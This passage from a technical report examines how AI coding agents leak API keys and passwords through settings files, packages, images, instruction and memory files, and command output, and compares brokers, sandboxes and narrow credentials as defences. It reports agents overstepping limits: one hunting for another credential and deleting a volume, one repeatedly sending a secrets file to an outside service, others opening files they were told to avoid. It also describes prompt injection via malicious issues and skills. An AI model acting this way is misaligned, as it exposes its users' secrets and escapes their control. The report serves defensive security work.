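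Cherny also said that Anthropic is "looking into what we can do to prevent this", and that the team would try approaches such as basic secret scanning, which might not fully solve the problem. He recommended using Claude Code's command classifier (auto mode) instead of permission rules, but agreed when a reader objected that the same exposure could occur in auto mode. According to iTnews, users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, so Anthropic had over a year to add a line to each project's `.gitignore`.

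Other tools have a similar weakness. Apiiro found secrets in the VS Code settings that specify which commands GitHub Copilot approves automatically.

### Packages and images built from the project folder

Publishing a project to npm, the registry where JavaScript developers share code, can leak the settings file even if Git ignores it. The npm tool builds a package from the project folder, leaving out the files named in `.npmignore`, or in the project's `.gitignore` if there is no `.npmignore`. It does not read the developer's personal Git ignore list, so Claude Code's ignore rule has no effect on the package. A developer can avoid this by using `package.json` to list the files to include, and can preview the contents with `npm pack --dry-run`.

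Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* measured how often this happens. Lakera, owned by the security company Check Point, inspected about 46,500 new and updated npm packages. It found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 files in 30 packages contained credentials. The credentials included GitHub tokens, tokens that control Telegram bots, and tokens for publishing to npm. With a publishing token, a stranger could release a malicious new version of the package to everyone who uses it.

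Lakera doesn't describe any test of whether these credentials worked or explain how it recognised them, and its list includes email and password pairs for local test accounts. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* calls the credentials live, but "30 packages with live credentials" is probably too strong. The same leak can happen outside npm, because tools that build packages for Python, Ruby and Java can also include a hidden folder.

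The same thing can happen with container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. The common instruction `COPY . .` copies everything in the project folder into the image except what a `.dockerignore` file excludes. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from these settings files in public images on Docker Hub. One Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and deleting the settings file from the project does not remove the token from any of them.

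### Instruction files, memory files and transcripts

Developers usually put keys in instruction files on purpose, unlike the allow rules they add to a settings file by clicking. An agent cannot start the application without a working API key, so the developer pastes one into the instruction file. Radware's *The New .env* gives a typical example, a troubleshooting note for the error "API key invalid". The note shows a placeholder marked as wrong and, below it, its author's real key marked as right.

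Radware collected about 100,000 instruction files from some 45,000 public repositories. A deliberately broad text search flagged 24,441 of the files. Claude Haiku then classified each match as a usable secret, a weak one such as a test password, or a false alarm. The researchers checked 210 of these labels by hand, and about 88% of those marked usable were correct. After they reviewed every secret the model had accepted, about 100 usable secrets and 300 weak ones remained.

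Radware tested keys when the provider offered a harmless way to do so, such as listing the available models. Of the keys whose tests gave a clear result, 60% still worked, including passwords for production databases.

Radware reports in its summary that about 0.7% of files in one common type, AGENT.md, contained a real credential, but that figure includes weak credentials. Only 24 of 14,289 AGENT.md files, or 0.17%, contained a usable secret. For GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Gemini CLI, the figure was 0.21%. The sample leaves out CLAUDE.md and the more widely used AGENTS.md, the two files that most developers in this field are likely to have.

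Radware concludes that people, not agents, put the keys there, because only 10% to 16% of the commits that introduced a key showed a sign of AI authorship. But if an agent edits the file and the developer commits it by hand, the commit looks entirely human. The troubleshooting note with its crossed and ticked examples also looks like something a language model would write. Developers probably do paste most of these keys themselves, but agents could have written well over 16% of them.

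Agents certainly recorded some of the keys, because Radware found them under the heading "Gemini Added Memories", where Gemini CLI saves what it has been told to remember. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in memory files and in handoff and deployment notes. It is useful for an agent to record how it finally connected to a database after failed attempts, but the address that worked may contain the password.

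A key in an instruction file reaches the model's provider in every session, and the agent can copy it into a command, a note or a new source file. In two thirds of the repositories where Radware found a key, the key did not appear in the project's other documentation, so a developer who checked only the README would have missed it.

Claude Code keeps its transcripts outside the project by default, but some tools save conversations in a folder inside it, such as `.specstory/`, and developers commit that folder with the rest of the project. A transcript that never leaves the laptop is still a risk. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages, ran a secret scanner over its victims' files, and such a scan can easily find secrets in plain-text transcripts. GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security* claims that about 70% of the secrets the company catches in agent sessions are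 valid, and that laptops hold 15 times more valid secrets than Git repositories do. These figures are weaker evidence than GitGuardian's count of public files because they come from a page advertising a product that looks for secrets in agent sessions.

### MCP configurations

An MCP configuration often has to supply a tool's credential, as in this invented example for a database:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
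    "shop-db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/db-server"],
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URL":
          "postgres://shop_admin:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.example.com/shop"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code also accepts `"${DATABASE_URL}"` as the value and fills it in from the environment. But setup guides often show a literal value, and a developer who follows one has a working tool within a minute. Unlike the local settings file, `.mcp.json` belongs in the repository because it is meant to give the whole team the same tools, so an ignore rule is the wrong way to keep the credential out of version control.

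Hush Security studied about 82,000 MCP configurations from public GitHub repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. It found a literal credential in 12% of "credential slots", the places where a configuration supplies a credential. A file can have several slots, so the percentage of files containing a literal credential may differ. Hush recognised secrets by the formats that providers use. For values without a known format, it looked at their name, length and randomness. It did not try to log in with the credentials, so some may have stopped working.

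Hush's estimate depends heavily on those indirect signs because 55% of the literal credentials had no recognisable format. These credentials are also the hardest for ordinary scanners to detect. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could work out, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default.

The example also names the package without a version, so `npx` may fetch a newer release than the one the developer tried. Kapner and colleagues found such unpinned packages in 260 of the 1,063 setups that had an MCP configuration (24.5%). If an attacker takes over the package, the next release receives the database password at startup, even if the developer supplied it through a variable instead of writing it in the file.

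The study found no confirmed case of credentials leaking between components. An experimental rule that looked for credentials flowing to the network flagged six repositories. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, as intended. The sixth was a false match, because the rule treated code that counts a model's text tokens as code that handles access tokens. Other automated counts can include similar errors.

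### Comparing the counts

The studies differ in what they counted, so their percentages do not show which kind of file is most dangerous.

| Study | What it examined | Share with a secret | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | 104,185 local settings files on GitHub | 1.1% of files | Not tested |
| Lakera | 428 local settings files in npm packages | 7.7% of files | No test described |
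| Radware | About 100,000 instruction files | About 0.1% usable, 0.4% with weak ones | 60% of those it could test |
| Hush Security | Slots in about 82,000 MCP configurations | 12% of slots | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Local settings files uploaded since January 2025 | No share given | 17% of all those found |

Apiiro and Lakera examined the same kind of file, but Lakera's rate is seven times higher. Part of the difference may be that Lakera counted test passwords, which Apiiro's definition mostly excludes. Developers who publish packages may also run more commands that need a token. With only 33 files, Lakera's rate is uncertain.

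The 60% and 17% are not directly comparable either. Radware's 60% is the share of working keys among those it could test, while GitGuardian's 17% is a share of everything it found, including credentials it may have been unable to test. The true share of working credentials in the settings files could therefore be higher than 17%.

All of these studies cover public files. GitGuardian's report *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found that internal repositories were six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written directly into files. Fewer people can read an internal repository, but any employee, contractor or agent with access can read the secrets in it.

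### Generated code and the doubled leak rate

An agent can also write a secret into the program itself. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code*, from another security vendor, warns that assistants can read .env files and copy their values into generated code. A typical result might look like this:

```
db_url = os.environ.get("DATABASE_URL",
    "postgres://shop_admin:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.example.com/shop")
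```

The program falls back to the literal address when the environment variable isn't set, so it runs on every machine and passes its tests. As a result, nothing prompts the developer to look at the second line.

Websites carry a further risk because visitors' browsers download part of the code. Vite, a widely used tool for building websites, by default includes an environment variable in that part only if its name starts with `VITE_`. If an agent finds that `API_KEY` is undefined in the browser and renames it `VITE_API_KEY`, the error disappears, but every visitor can then read the key.

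GitGuardian has the only broad measurement of how often agents' commits leak secrets. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the overall rate for public GitHub commits. GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files.

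GitGuardian examined 1.94 billion commits that year, which works out to about 1.5 new secrets per 100 commits. A doubled rate would be about 3 per 100. That is a large difference, but the comparison can't show whether the agent caused it.

One problem is that the two groups of commits come from different projects. Public GitHub includes mature libraries, documentation fixes and automatic updates, most of which never involve a key. Developers often use Claude Code to build something new that connects to several paid services. If new projects leaked 4 secrets per 100 commits and established ones leaked 1, with or without an agent, and new projects made up a sixth of all commits, the overall rate would be 1.5. If new projects made up two thirds of Claude Code's commits, its rate would be 3, even though the agent caused none of the leaks. These figures are invented, but they show how a difference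 between projects could double the rate.

People who use agents also differ from those who don't. Someone building their first application with an agent may not know that a key in a public repository is a problem, and might have committed one by hand too. Commit size also varies, so if an agent's typical commit contains twice as many new lines as a person's, it could leak twice as many credentials per commit at the same rate per line.

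The label on the commits is also imprecise. Claude Code normally adds a line naming itself as co-author, but developers can switch this off, and the line doesn't show who supplied the secret. The baseline of commits without the line may therefore include code written by Claude Code or another agent.

GitGuardian's report attributes the result to the "human factor" and does not claim that Claude Code is unusually careless. Help Net Security explains that developers produce code faster than they decide where to store credentials. But speed alone does not explain the result, because someone who works twice as fast makes twice as many commits and leaks twice as many secrets, so the rate per commit stays the same. For the rate to rise, each commit has to contain more code, involve more credentials or get less review.

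A year earlier, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) had a chapter titled "Copilot increases secrets incidence rate by 40%". "Increases" implies causation, but a comparison between Copilot users and everyone else would have the same weaknesses.

A better test would follow the same developers before and after they start using an agent, count secrets per line of new code, and compare projects of the same age. An experiment could go further by giving developers identical tasks that need a key and randomly assigning an agent to half of them. For allow rules, the cause is already clear because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour. In tests with both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, it approved a command that contained a secret, and Claude Code wrote the secret to the file each time.

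## Letting an agent use a credential without reading it

Many of the leaks described above started with a secret in an agent's context. A query on a live database needs a password, but the model doesn't have to read it, since only the program that connects to the database uses it. Developers can pass the credential to that program in several ways, which differ in how much the agent can see and how many places store a copy.

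### From a pasted password to a secret reference

A password that a developer pastes into the prompt spreads furthest, because it reaches the model's provider, the transcript and any file the agent copies it into. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide such a leak into five stages: somebody introduces the secret, the agent's systems copy it, an attack or an ordinary model error exposes or misuses it, somebody gains the access it gives, and the secret keeps working until it is revoked. Keeping the value away from the model prevents the first two stages.

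A .env file keeps the value out of the prompt until something reads the file. This can happen by accident, because `grep -r DATABASE_URL .` prints the whole matching line, including the password. Any other program running under the developer's account can also read the file, and backup software can copy it.

A developer can instead set an environment variable for a single command, as in this script, `check-db`:

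```
#!/bin/sh
PGPASSWORD="$(cat ~/.shop-db-password)" \
  psql -h db.example.com -U shop_admin -d shop -c "$1"
```

When the agent runs `./check-db "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"`, only the query and a number appear in the transcript. This prevents accidental exposure of the password but not deliberate reading. The script runs under the same account as the agent's other commands, so the agent can open the password file. It can also run `./check-db '\! printenv PGPASSWORD'`, since `\!` makes psql run a shell command, which inherits the variable. On Linux, other programs under the same account can usually read the variable too while psql is running.

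Setting a credential as an environment variable for the whole terminal is riskier than setting it for a single command, because every command the agent runs may then inherit it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many agent frameworks instruct developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. The harness may also save the variables. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's command-line version stores snapshots of the shell, including secrets, as plain text in its local state folder. The claim comes from a personal blog, but a developer can test it by setting a variable to a dummy value, starting Codex and searching the folder for that value. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that removes variables with credential-like names before the agent starts, though the agent can still read a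 secret from a project file.

A secret reference replaces the value with its name in a secret manager. In a .env file, a reference to an entry in the password manager 1Password looks like this:

```
DATABASE_URL="op://shop/staging-db/url"
```

The command `op run --env-file=.env -- npm test` looks up the secret named in `.env` and passes it to `npm test` as an environment variable. An agent that reads `.env` learns only the secret's name. But the tests and any programs they start receive the real value and can write it to a debug log or a crash report. If the developer has already authorised 1Password's tool in that terminal, the agent can also get the value directly with `op read`.

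Some secret managers hide values from agents. Phase's *OpenAI Codex* recommends a setting that shows Codex `[REDACTED]` in place of secrets while still letting it run programs that receive them. This protects against accidental display, but it probably wouldn't stop a program written by the agent from saving the secrets to a file.

### How a broker handles a request

A credential broker is a separate process that holds the secret and makes the authenticated request itself, so neither the agent nor any program it runs receives the value. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype in detail. Suppose an agent wants to read yesterday's orders through a shop's API. In simplified form, it asks for this:

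```
{
  "secret": "SHOP_API_KEY",
  "method": "GET",
  "host": "api.example.com",
  "path": "/v1/orders"
}
```

The broker handles the request in six steps:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so a process cannot pretend to be another one.
2. The agent names the credential and the action, as above.
3. The broker compares them with its policy and either allows the action, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it allows the action, it returns a handle, a temporary reference that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of calls.
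4. The agent sends its request with the handle. The broker checks that nobody is replaying an old message, compares the method, host, path and body with what it allowed, and rejects any authorization header that the agent added.
5. The broker attaches the key and sends the request.
6. The broker removes credentials from the response, passes the rest to the agent and adds an entry to a log designed to reveal later tampering.

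For SSH, which developers use to run commands on remote servers, the broker checks the server's identity against a stored key and then runs the command itself. Forwarding SSH access to the agent would let it use the credential for commands nobody had approved.

Jin and colleagues used scripted prompts to try to extract an API key. The key leaked in every trial with two systems that gave it directly to the agent, but never with CapSeal. CapSeal's design nearly guarantees this result, since the agent had no key to reveal. None of the systems leaked an SSH key or allowed an unauthorised request, so the other security tests can't distinguish them. On local servers, CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a command.

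*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simpler broker for healthcare agents. A second container beside each agent holds the keys, and the agent sends requests without them to a local address. An earlier audit had found keys in shell startup files, .env files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

Some programs are hard to route through a broker. Anthropic explains that a proxy can add a key to an encrypted HTTPS request only if it decrypts the request first, which requires the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore proxy settings. Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool that passes the agent's query to a service outside the agent's environment and returns the rows. If the developer turned `check-db` into such a service, the agent could no longer open the password file. The service would also have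 to accept only SQL and refuse psql's own commands, such as `\!`.

### A vault test in September 2026

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each key in a "connector", which links the key to one API's address. Code in the agent's sandbox receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the key to requests to that address.

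The study consisted of two experiments, each with one connector. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers ran fixed probes in Python from inside the sandbox and set the expected outcome of each probe beforehand. All 16 probes that they evaluated had the expected security outcome:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code had supplied no key.
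- The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 usual locations for credential files.
- Three websites that repeat the headers they receive showed no key.
- OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there.
- The internal addresses from which AWS and Google Cloud machines get credentials did not respond.

The successful GitHub request is essential, because a sandbox without any key would have passed most of the other probes.

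The FRED connector sent the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address and returned an error. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not have used the service. The 16 passes do not reflect this failure because Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment, because no successful request proves that the vault was supplying a key at all. The researchers' search for common key formats could also have missed a FRED key, which is a plain string of letters and digits.

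The study has no baseline because the researchers never ran the same probes without the vault. They published "before" and "after" scores for eight threats, but they calculated each score by multiplying their own 1-to-5 ratings of likelihood and impact. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect the agent, fell from 25 to 12.

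The vault kept the key from the agent in a test of 16 fixed probes, run in a set-up that the vault's maker chose. The test does not show how well the vault would withstand an attacker. For example, Kenney and colleagues did not test whether the vault would send the key to a different address if an approved service redirected the request there.

### What a broker cannot prevent

An agent can do harm with a credential it never sees. If PocketOS had kept its token in a broker that forwarded every request to Railway, the broker would have attached the token to the agent's deletion request, and Railway would still have deleted the volume. For this reason, Kenney and colleagues lowered their rating for connectors with too much access only from 20 to 15.

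To prevent that deletion, the broker would have needed a policy against deleting volumes. Such a policy can be harder to write for an API that uses GraphQL, as Railway's does. In many APIs, the method and path show what a request does, but GraphQL reads and deletions go to the same address, so the broker has to examine the request body to tell them apart.

An agent can also leak private data through a permitted service. An agent that is allowed to write to GitHub can post the contents of a private file in a public issue, and the broker will attach the token to the request.

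The response to a brokered request may also contain secrets. The broker can remove the key it attached because it has the value to match against, but it may not detect others. A request to create an API key usually returns that key, and a query on a settings table may return customers' passwords. Filters can redact values in known formats but will miss many others. If the purpose of a request is to return a secret, the broker should either refuse it or store the secret itself and give the agent only a name for it.

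A broker that works poorly can also make leaks more likely. A developer an hour from a deadline who sees an error like the one from FRED may paste the key into the prompt instead.

### Scope, lifetime and read-only access

Since neither the agent nor the broker is perfectly reliable, the credential itself should permit as little as possible. For the earlier question of when the application last wrote to `orders_old`, the agent needs to read one column of one table. A database administrator can create a PostgreSQL account for this:

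```
CREATE ROLE shop_check LOGIN VALID UNTIL '2026-10-07 11:00+00';
GRANT SELECT (created_at) ON orders_old TO shop_check;
```

The administrator then sets a password with psql's `\password` command, which does not display it. The password stops working at 11:00, but PostgreSQL doesn't end sessions that are already open.

Suppose the agent prints a password at 10:00 and a thief obtains the transcript at 16:00. The consequences depend on the account:

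| Leaked password | What the thief can do at 16:00 |
|---|---|
| Administrator, no expiry | Read, change or delete every table until someone changes the password |
| Administrator, expires at 11:00 | Nothing with the password |
| Full access to `orders_old`, no expiry | Read, change or delete the rows of one table until someone changes the password |
| Read access to `created_at`, no expiry | Read the dates of old orders |
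| Read access to `created_at`, expires at 11:00 | Nothing with the password |

A thief can use a stolen password before it expires. If malware copied the administrator's password at 10:05 and the password expired at 11:00, the malware would have 55 minutes of full access, which is enough to delete everything. Read-only access would prevent the deletion, but if the account could read all customer data, the malware could still steal it.

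The agent should use the read-only account for its checks and get a write credential only for the approved change. The separation fails if both passwords are in the same .env file. The PocketOS agent went looking for another credential when the one it had didn't work for its task.

A program also has to issue the short-lived credentials. AWS can issue credentials that last 15 minutes, but an agent that can read the login used to request them can keep requesting new ones.

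Some products set narrow limits themselves. By default, the token that GitHub gives its Copilot cloud agent works only in the repository where the agent is running. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* describes custom secrets that the developer assigns to exact host names, with no wildcards. The developer can also restrict a secret to one sandbox. These limits, like those on Railway's narrower tokens, control where a credential works but not which operations it permits there.

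### Keys that cannot leave the machine

A broker usually stores secrets that anyone who breaks into it can copy and use elsewhere. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing them with keys that hardware never releases. The design responds to four failures that recurred in five incidents from 2025 and 2026:

- **F1, ambient bearer secrets.** Programs on the machine can read a credential that works from anywhere. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious package versions took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.
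- **F2, in-agent controls.** The safeguards run inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them. Settings files in some repositories bypassed coding agents' trust prompts in this way.
- **F3, over-broad scope.** The credential permits more than the task needs. In 2025, a malicious GitHub issue caused an agent to publish the contents of private repositories, because one token covered every repository the user could reach.
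- **F4, missing attribution.** The service cannot tell the agent's actions from those of its owner, and no record connects an action to the person who approved it.

Ganesan's design is based on passkeys, which let a person log in to a website with a key stored on their phone or computer. A security chip creates a separate private key for each agent and service. When the agent logs in, the service sends a random challenge. The harness adds the service's address, taken from the live connection, and the chip signs both. If a malicious web page sends the agent to an imitation of GitHub, the resulting signature won't work on the real GitHub.

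A person also signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. The mandate lists the allowed services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Before the agent can publish a package, for example, the person may have to approve that exact action on their phone. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The hardware improves on a broker mainly in how it addresses F1, because a thief cannot copy the key, and a stolen token is useless without it. The mandate addresses F3 and F4. Ganesan says existing vaults and proxies solve only part of F1. This understates what CapSeal does, since it also enforces its policy outside the agent and limits each request.

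Ganesan expects that the system would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but has not built or tested it. For the Nx attack, this expectation assumes that no ordinary keys remain on the developer's disk.

The hardware stops malware on the same computer from copying the key, but the malware could still request a signature, and most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request. Another obstacle is that services have to accept the new logins. Ganesan cites an analysis by Astrix Security of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For services that support none of the necessary standards, the design falls back on a broker.

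### What current coding agents offer

In their 2026 documentation, OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic describe quite different defaults.

| Product | What the agent's commands can read | What they cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Ordinary environment variables | Secrets, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts |
| Copilot cloud agent | Most "Agents" secrets, as environment variables | Secrets reserved for MCP servers, and those of GitHub Actions |
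| Claude Code in the cloud | All environment variables | The user's GitHub token, if the proxy handles it |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Credential files and variables, by default | Those that the developer blocks or masks |

OpenAI has the strictest default for secrets. Codex makes them available only during setup, for example to install private packages, and the agent then works offline unless the developer allows internet access. But according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so a developer who enters a key as a variable gives it to the agent. A setup script can also expose a secret by writing it to a file that the agent can later read. Withholding a secret prevents the agent from testing code that needs it.

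Copilot can test such code because it receives the secret. GitHub introduced the separate "Agents" category in May 2026. Administrators had previously configured each repository individually, according to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Sharing one secret across many repositories is convenient, but it gives every agent session in them access to that secret. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* says that GitHub masks secret values in session logs and gives secrets whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_` only to MCP servers.

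Claude Code's cloud sessions have no secrets store, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* advises against putting keys in environment variables because anyone who uses the environment can read them. For GitHub, the agent's machine holds a limited credential, which a proxy run by Anthropic checks and exchanges for the real token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy also checks the Git operation, for example to make sure the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

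Anthropic suggests checking whether the proxy is handling a session by having Claude run `echo $GH_TOKEN`, which should print the placeholder `proxy-injected`. If the user has set a token, the same command prints the token into the transcript, so it is safer to compare the variable with the placeholder without printing its value.

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox can block credentials or mask them. A masked variable contains a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the developer has approved. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name each one. Masking also requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, the sandbox blocks masked files entirely, so tools that log in with them don't work inside it. On Linux, the developer can supply a pattern to find the secret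 in a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the whole file.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A "never read .env" rule in CLAUDE.md is only a request to the model. Rules like this probably prevent many accidents, but they didn't stop the PocketOS agent, and a model can forget a rule, misjudge an exception or follow a malicious instruction instead.

The harness enforces permission rules, so the model cannot ignore them. But the harness checks a shell command by its text before the command runs, so a rule against `cat .env` does not match a Python program that opens the same file. A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system restricts the running process, regardless of the command's text. OpenAI's Codex similarly separates sandbox mode, which determines what commands can do, from approval policy, which determines when Codex must request approval.

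In Claude Code, a developer can combine a permission rule with the sandbox:

```
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(./.env)"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The deny rule stops Claude's file-reading tool. Claude Code also adds the rule to the sandbox's configuration, so the Python program fails as well. If a developer blocks the file only with `denyRead` in the sandbox settings, the file-reading tool can still open it.

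The last two settings keep Claude Code from falling back to running commands outside the sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and even when it is enabled, Claude Code normally runs commands without it if a missing component prevents it from starting. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. Claude can also normally retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables these retries. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically) still run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, as do any commands the developer has exempted.

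These limits also apply to the application the agent is building. If the application loads its settings from .env, it can't do so inside the sandbox, so the developer has to supply harmless test values or use a broker. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access any credentials available in its environment, so the developer should assume that the agent can read any secret the application can read.

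Instructions are still useful for choices that the system cannot make. For example, a team can ask the agent to query `shop_check` before requesting write access. If the agent requests write access first, the broker or a person can still refuse.

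## Inspecting a system without printing its secrets

Commands that show an agent the state of a system often show its passwords too. For example, `docker inspect` reports whether a container is running, but it also prints every environment variable in the container's configuration. All of that output enters the agent's context, so a production password may be sent to the model's provider and saved in the transcript. An agent that skips the command has to guess the container's state, but it can usually avoid both problems by requesting only the information it needs.

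### Ten sessions with the same file

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described a case that its monitoring product, AI Scout, had detected. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one token, used to access the code-hosting service GitLab. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

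The assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It listed every environment variable on the computer instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The only source for this case is NordLayer, which sells the product that found it. The report names neither the customer nor the assistant, so outsiders cannot check the details.

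An accident in an unrelated experiment makes the last step more believable. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents on small test projects with their permission prompts off. His test program had left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment, and in one run an agent listed the environment and printed all four. This was rare among the experiment's 807 recorded steps, but the run belonged to a set of tasks built around an expired credential. NordLayer's assistant and the PocketOS agent also went looking after a credential was missing or did not work, so agents may most need a clear instruction to stop and ask when they lack a working credential.

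Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer blames the repetition on agents' failure to retain rules between sessions. But the project's instructions sent the assistant to that file, and they probably reached every new session. A better instruction would have reached every session too. For example, it could give a command that takes one value from the file and passes it straight to GitLab's command-line tool:

```
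GITLAB_TOKEN="$(sed -n 's/^GITLAB_TOKEN=//p' .env)" glab mr diff 412
```

The transcript then receives the proposed changes but not the token. If the file is missing, the error message contains only its name.

A general request to be careful is less useful. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) planted realistic secrets in six open-source projects and recorded everything that Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When he asked for help setting up a project, every agent sent at least one secret from each project in every run. When he added "without leaking any secrets", Claude sent more. Agents also opened configuration files that he had told them never to open. The models date from 2025, and Roleke sells a gateway that filters such traffic, so the test is weak evidence about current agents.

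### Scripts that print credentials

Even an agent that chooses its commands carefully can receive a secret if a script prints one. This often happens with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

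A search of the text and code reduced the sample to 3,156 candidate skills. Chen and colleagues ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container, using mock credentials with a unique marker for each skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in the content the skill processed. They then manually reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They classified 437 of these as careless and 83 as malicious.

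Printed output carried secrets to the model in 394 of the 520 affected skills (75.8%). Files exposed them in 97 skills, and 68 skills sent them to an attacker's server. Some skills leaked in more than one way. One Google Workspace skill printed both of the user's login tokens, probably for debugging. A print statement does little harm while only the developer reads the terminal, but when an agent runs the script, the harness adds the printed text to the model's context.

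Chen and colleagues also attribute 73.5% of vulnerabilities to debug logging, counting only the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness. Among all 1,708 issues, including the malicious ones, the share is 59%. They call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, but that figure includes skills that only print a credential into the context. To use such a credential, an attacker would still have to trick the agent into revealing it or obtain the transcript.

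The 3.1% figure comes from one marketplace and is probably too low even there, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another. A developer can repeat the useful part of the test by running an unfamiliar skill with a dummy key and searching its output for that key.

### Narrower forms of common inspections

The agent can often replace a broad inspection with one that prints only the fact it needs.

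| Inspection | What it can expose | Narrower form |
|---|---|---|
| `env` | The value of every environment variable | `python3 -c 'import os; print(*os.environ, sep="\n")'` prints only names |
| `ps aux` | Passwords in other programs' commands | `ps -e -o pid,comm` omits the arguments |
| `docker inspect shop-web` | The container's environment variables | `docker inspect --format '{{.State.Status}}' shop-web` |
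| `kubectl describe pod shop-web` | Passwords written directly into the configuration | `kubectl get pod shop-web` |
| `kubectl get secret shop-db -o yaml` | Secret values in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse | `kubectl describe secret shop-db` prints names and sizes |
| `terraform output -json` | All outputs, including sensitive ones | `terraform output` hides outputs marked sensitive |
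| `terraform state pull` | The whole state file | `terraform state list` |
| `curl -v` | The request's authorization header | `curl -sS -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n'` prints only the status |

These details can change between versions, so a developer should try each command with a dummy secret first. The Terraform rows are easy to get wrong because one command may hide a value that another prints. HashiCorp's *Output data from Terraform* explains that Terraform hides a sensitive output after `apply` but prints it if the user asks for it by name or requests JSON. The state file stores it as plain text either way.

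A narrower command can still print secrets. `env | cut -d= -f1` is meant to print only variable names, but `cut` prints any line without an equals sign in full. If a variable contains a private key, which spans many lines, the command will print parts of the key. The Python command in the table avoids this because it never reads the values as text.

Error messages need the same care, because some database libraries include the whole connection string when a connection fails. In the `orders_old` example, the agent printed that string itself to find out where it was connecting. It needed only the server's name:

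```
python3 -c 'import os, urllib.parse as u
print(u.urlsplit(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]).hostname)'
db.example.com
```

Printing the port as well can expose part of the password. If the password contains an unencoded slash, Python parses the part before the slash as the port and includes it in an error message.

Some tools request more data than they need. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, includes a task based on a Claude Code bug report. The agent has to count errors with a tool whose description requests the raw environment variables, although the query works without them. A safe agent leaves them out. The test plants fake secrets in the environment and searches the arguments the tool received for them, so the result does not depend on the agent's account of what it sent.

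### Testing a credential without displaying it

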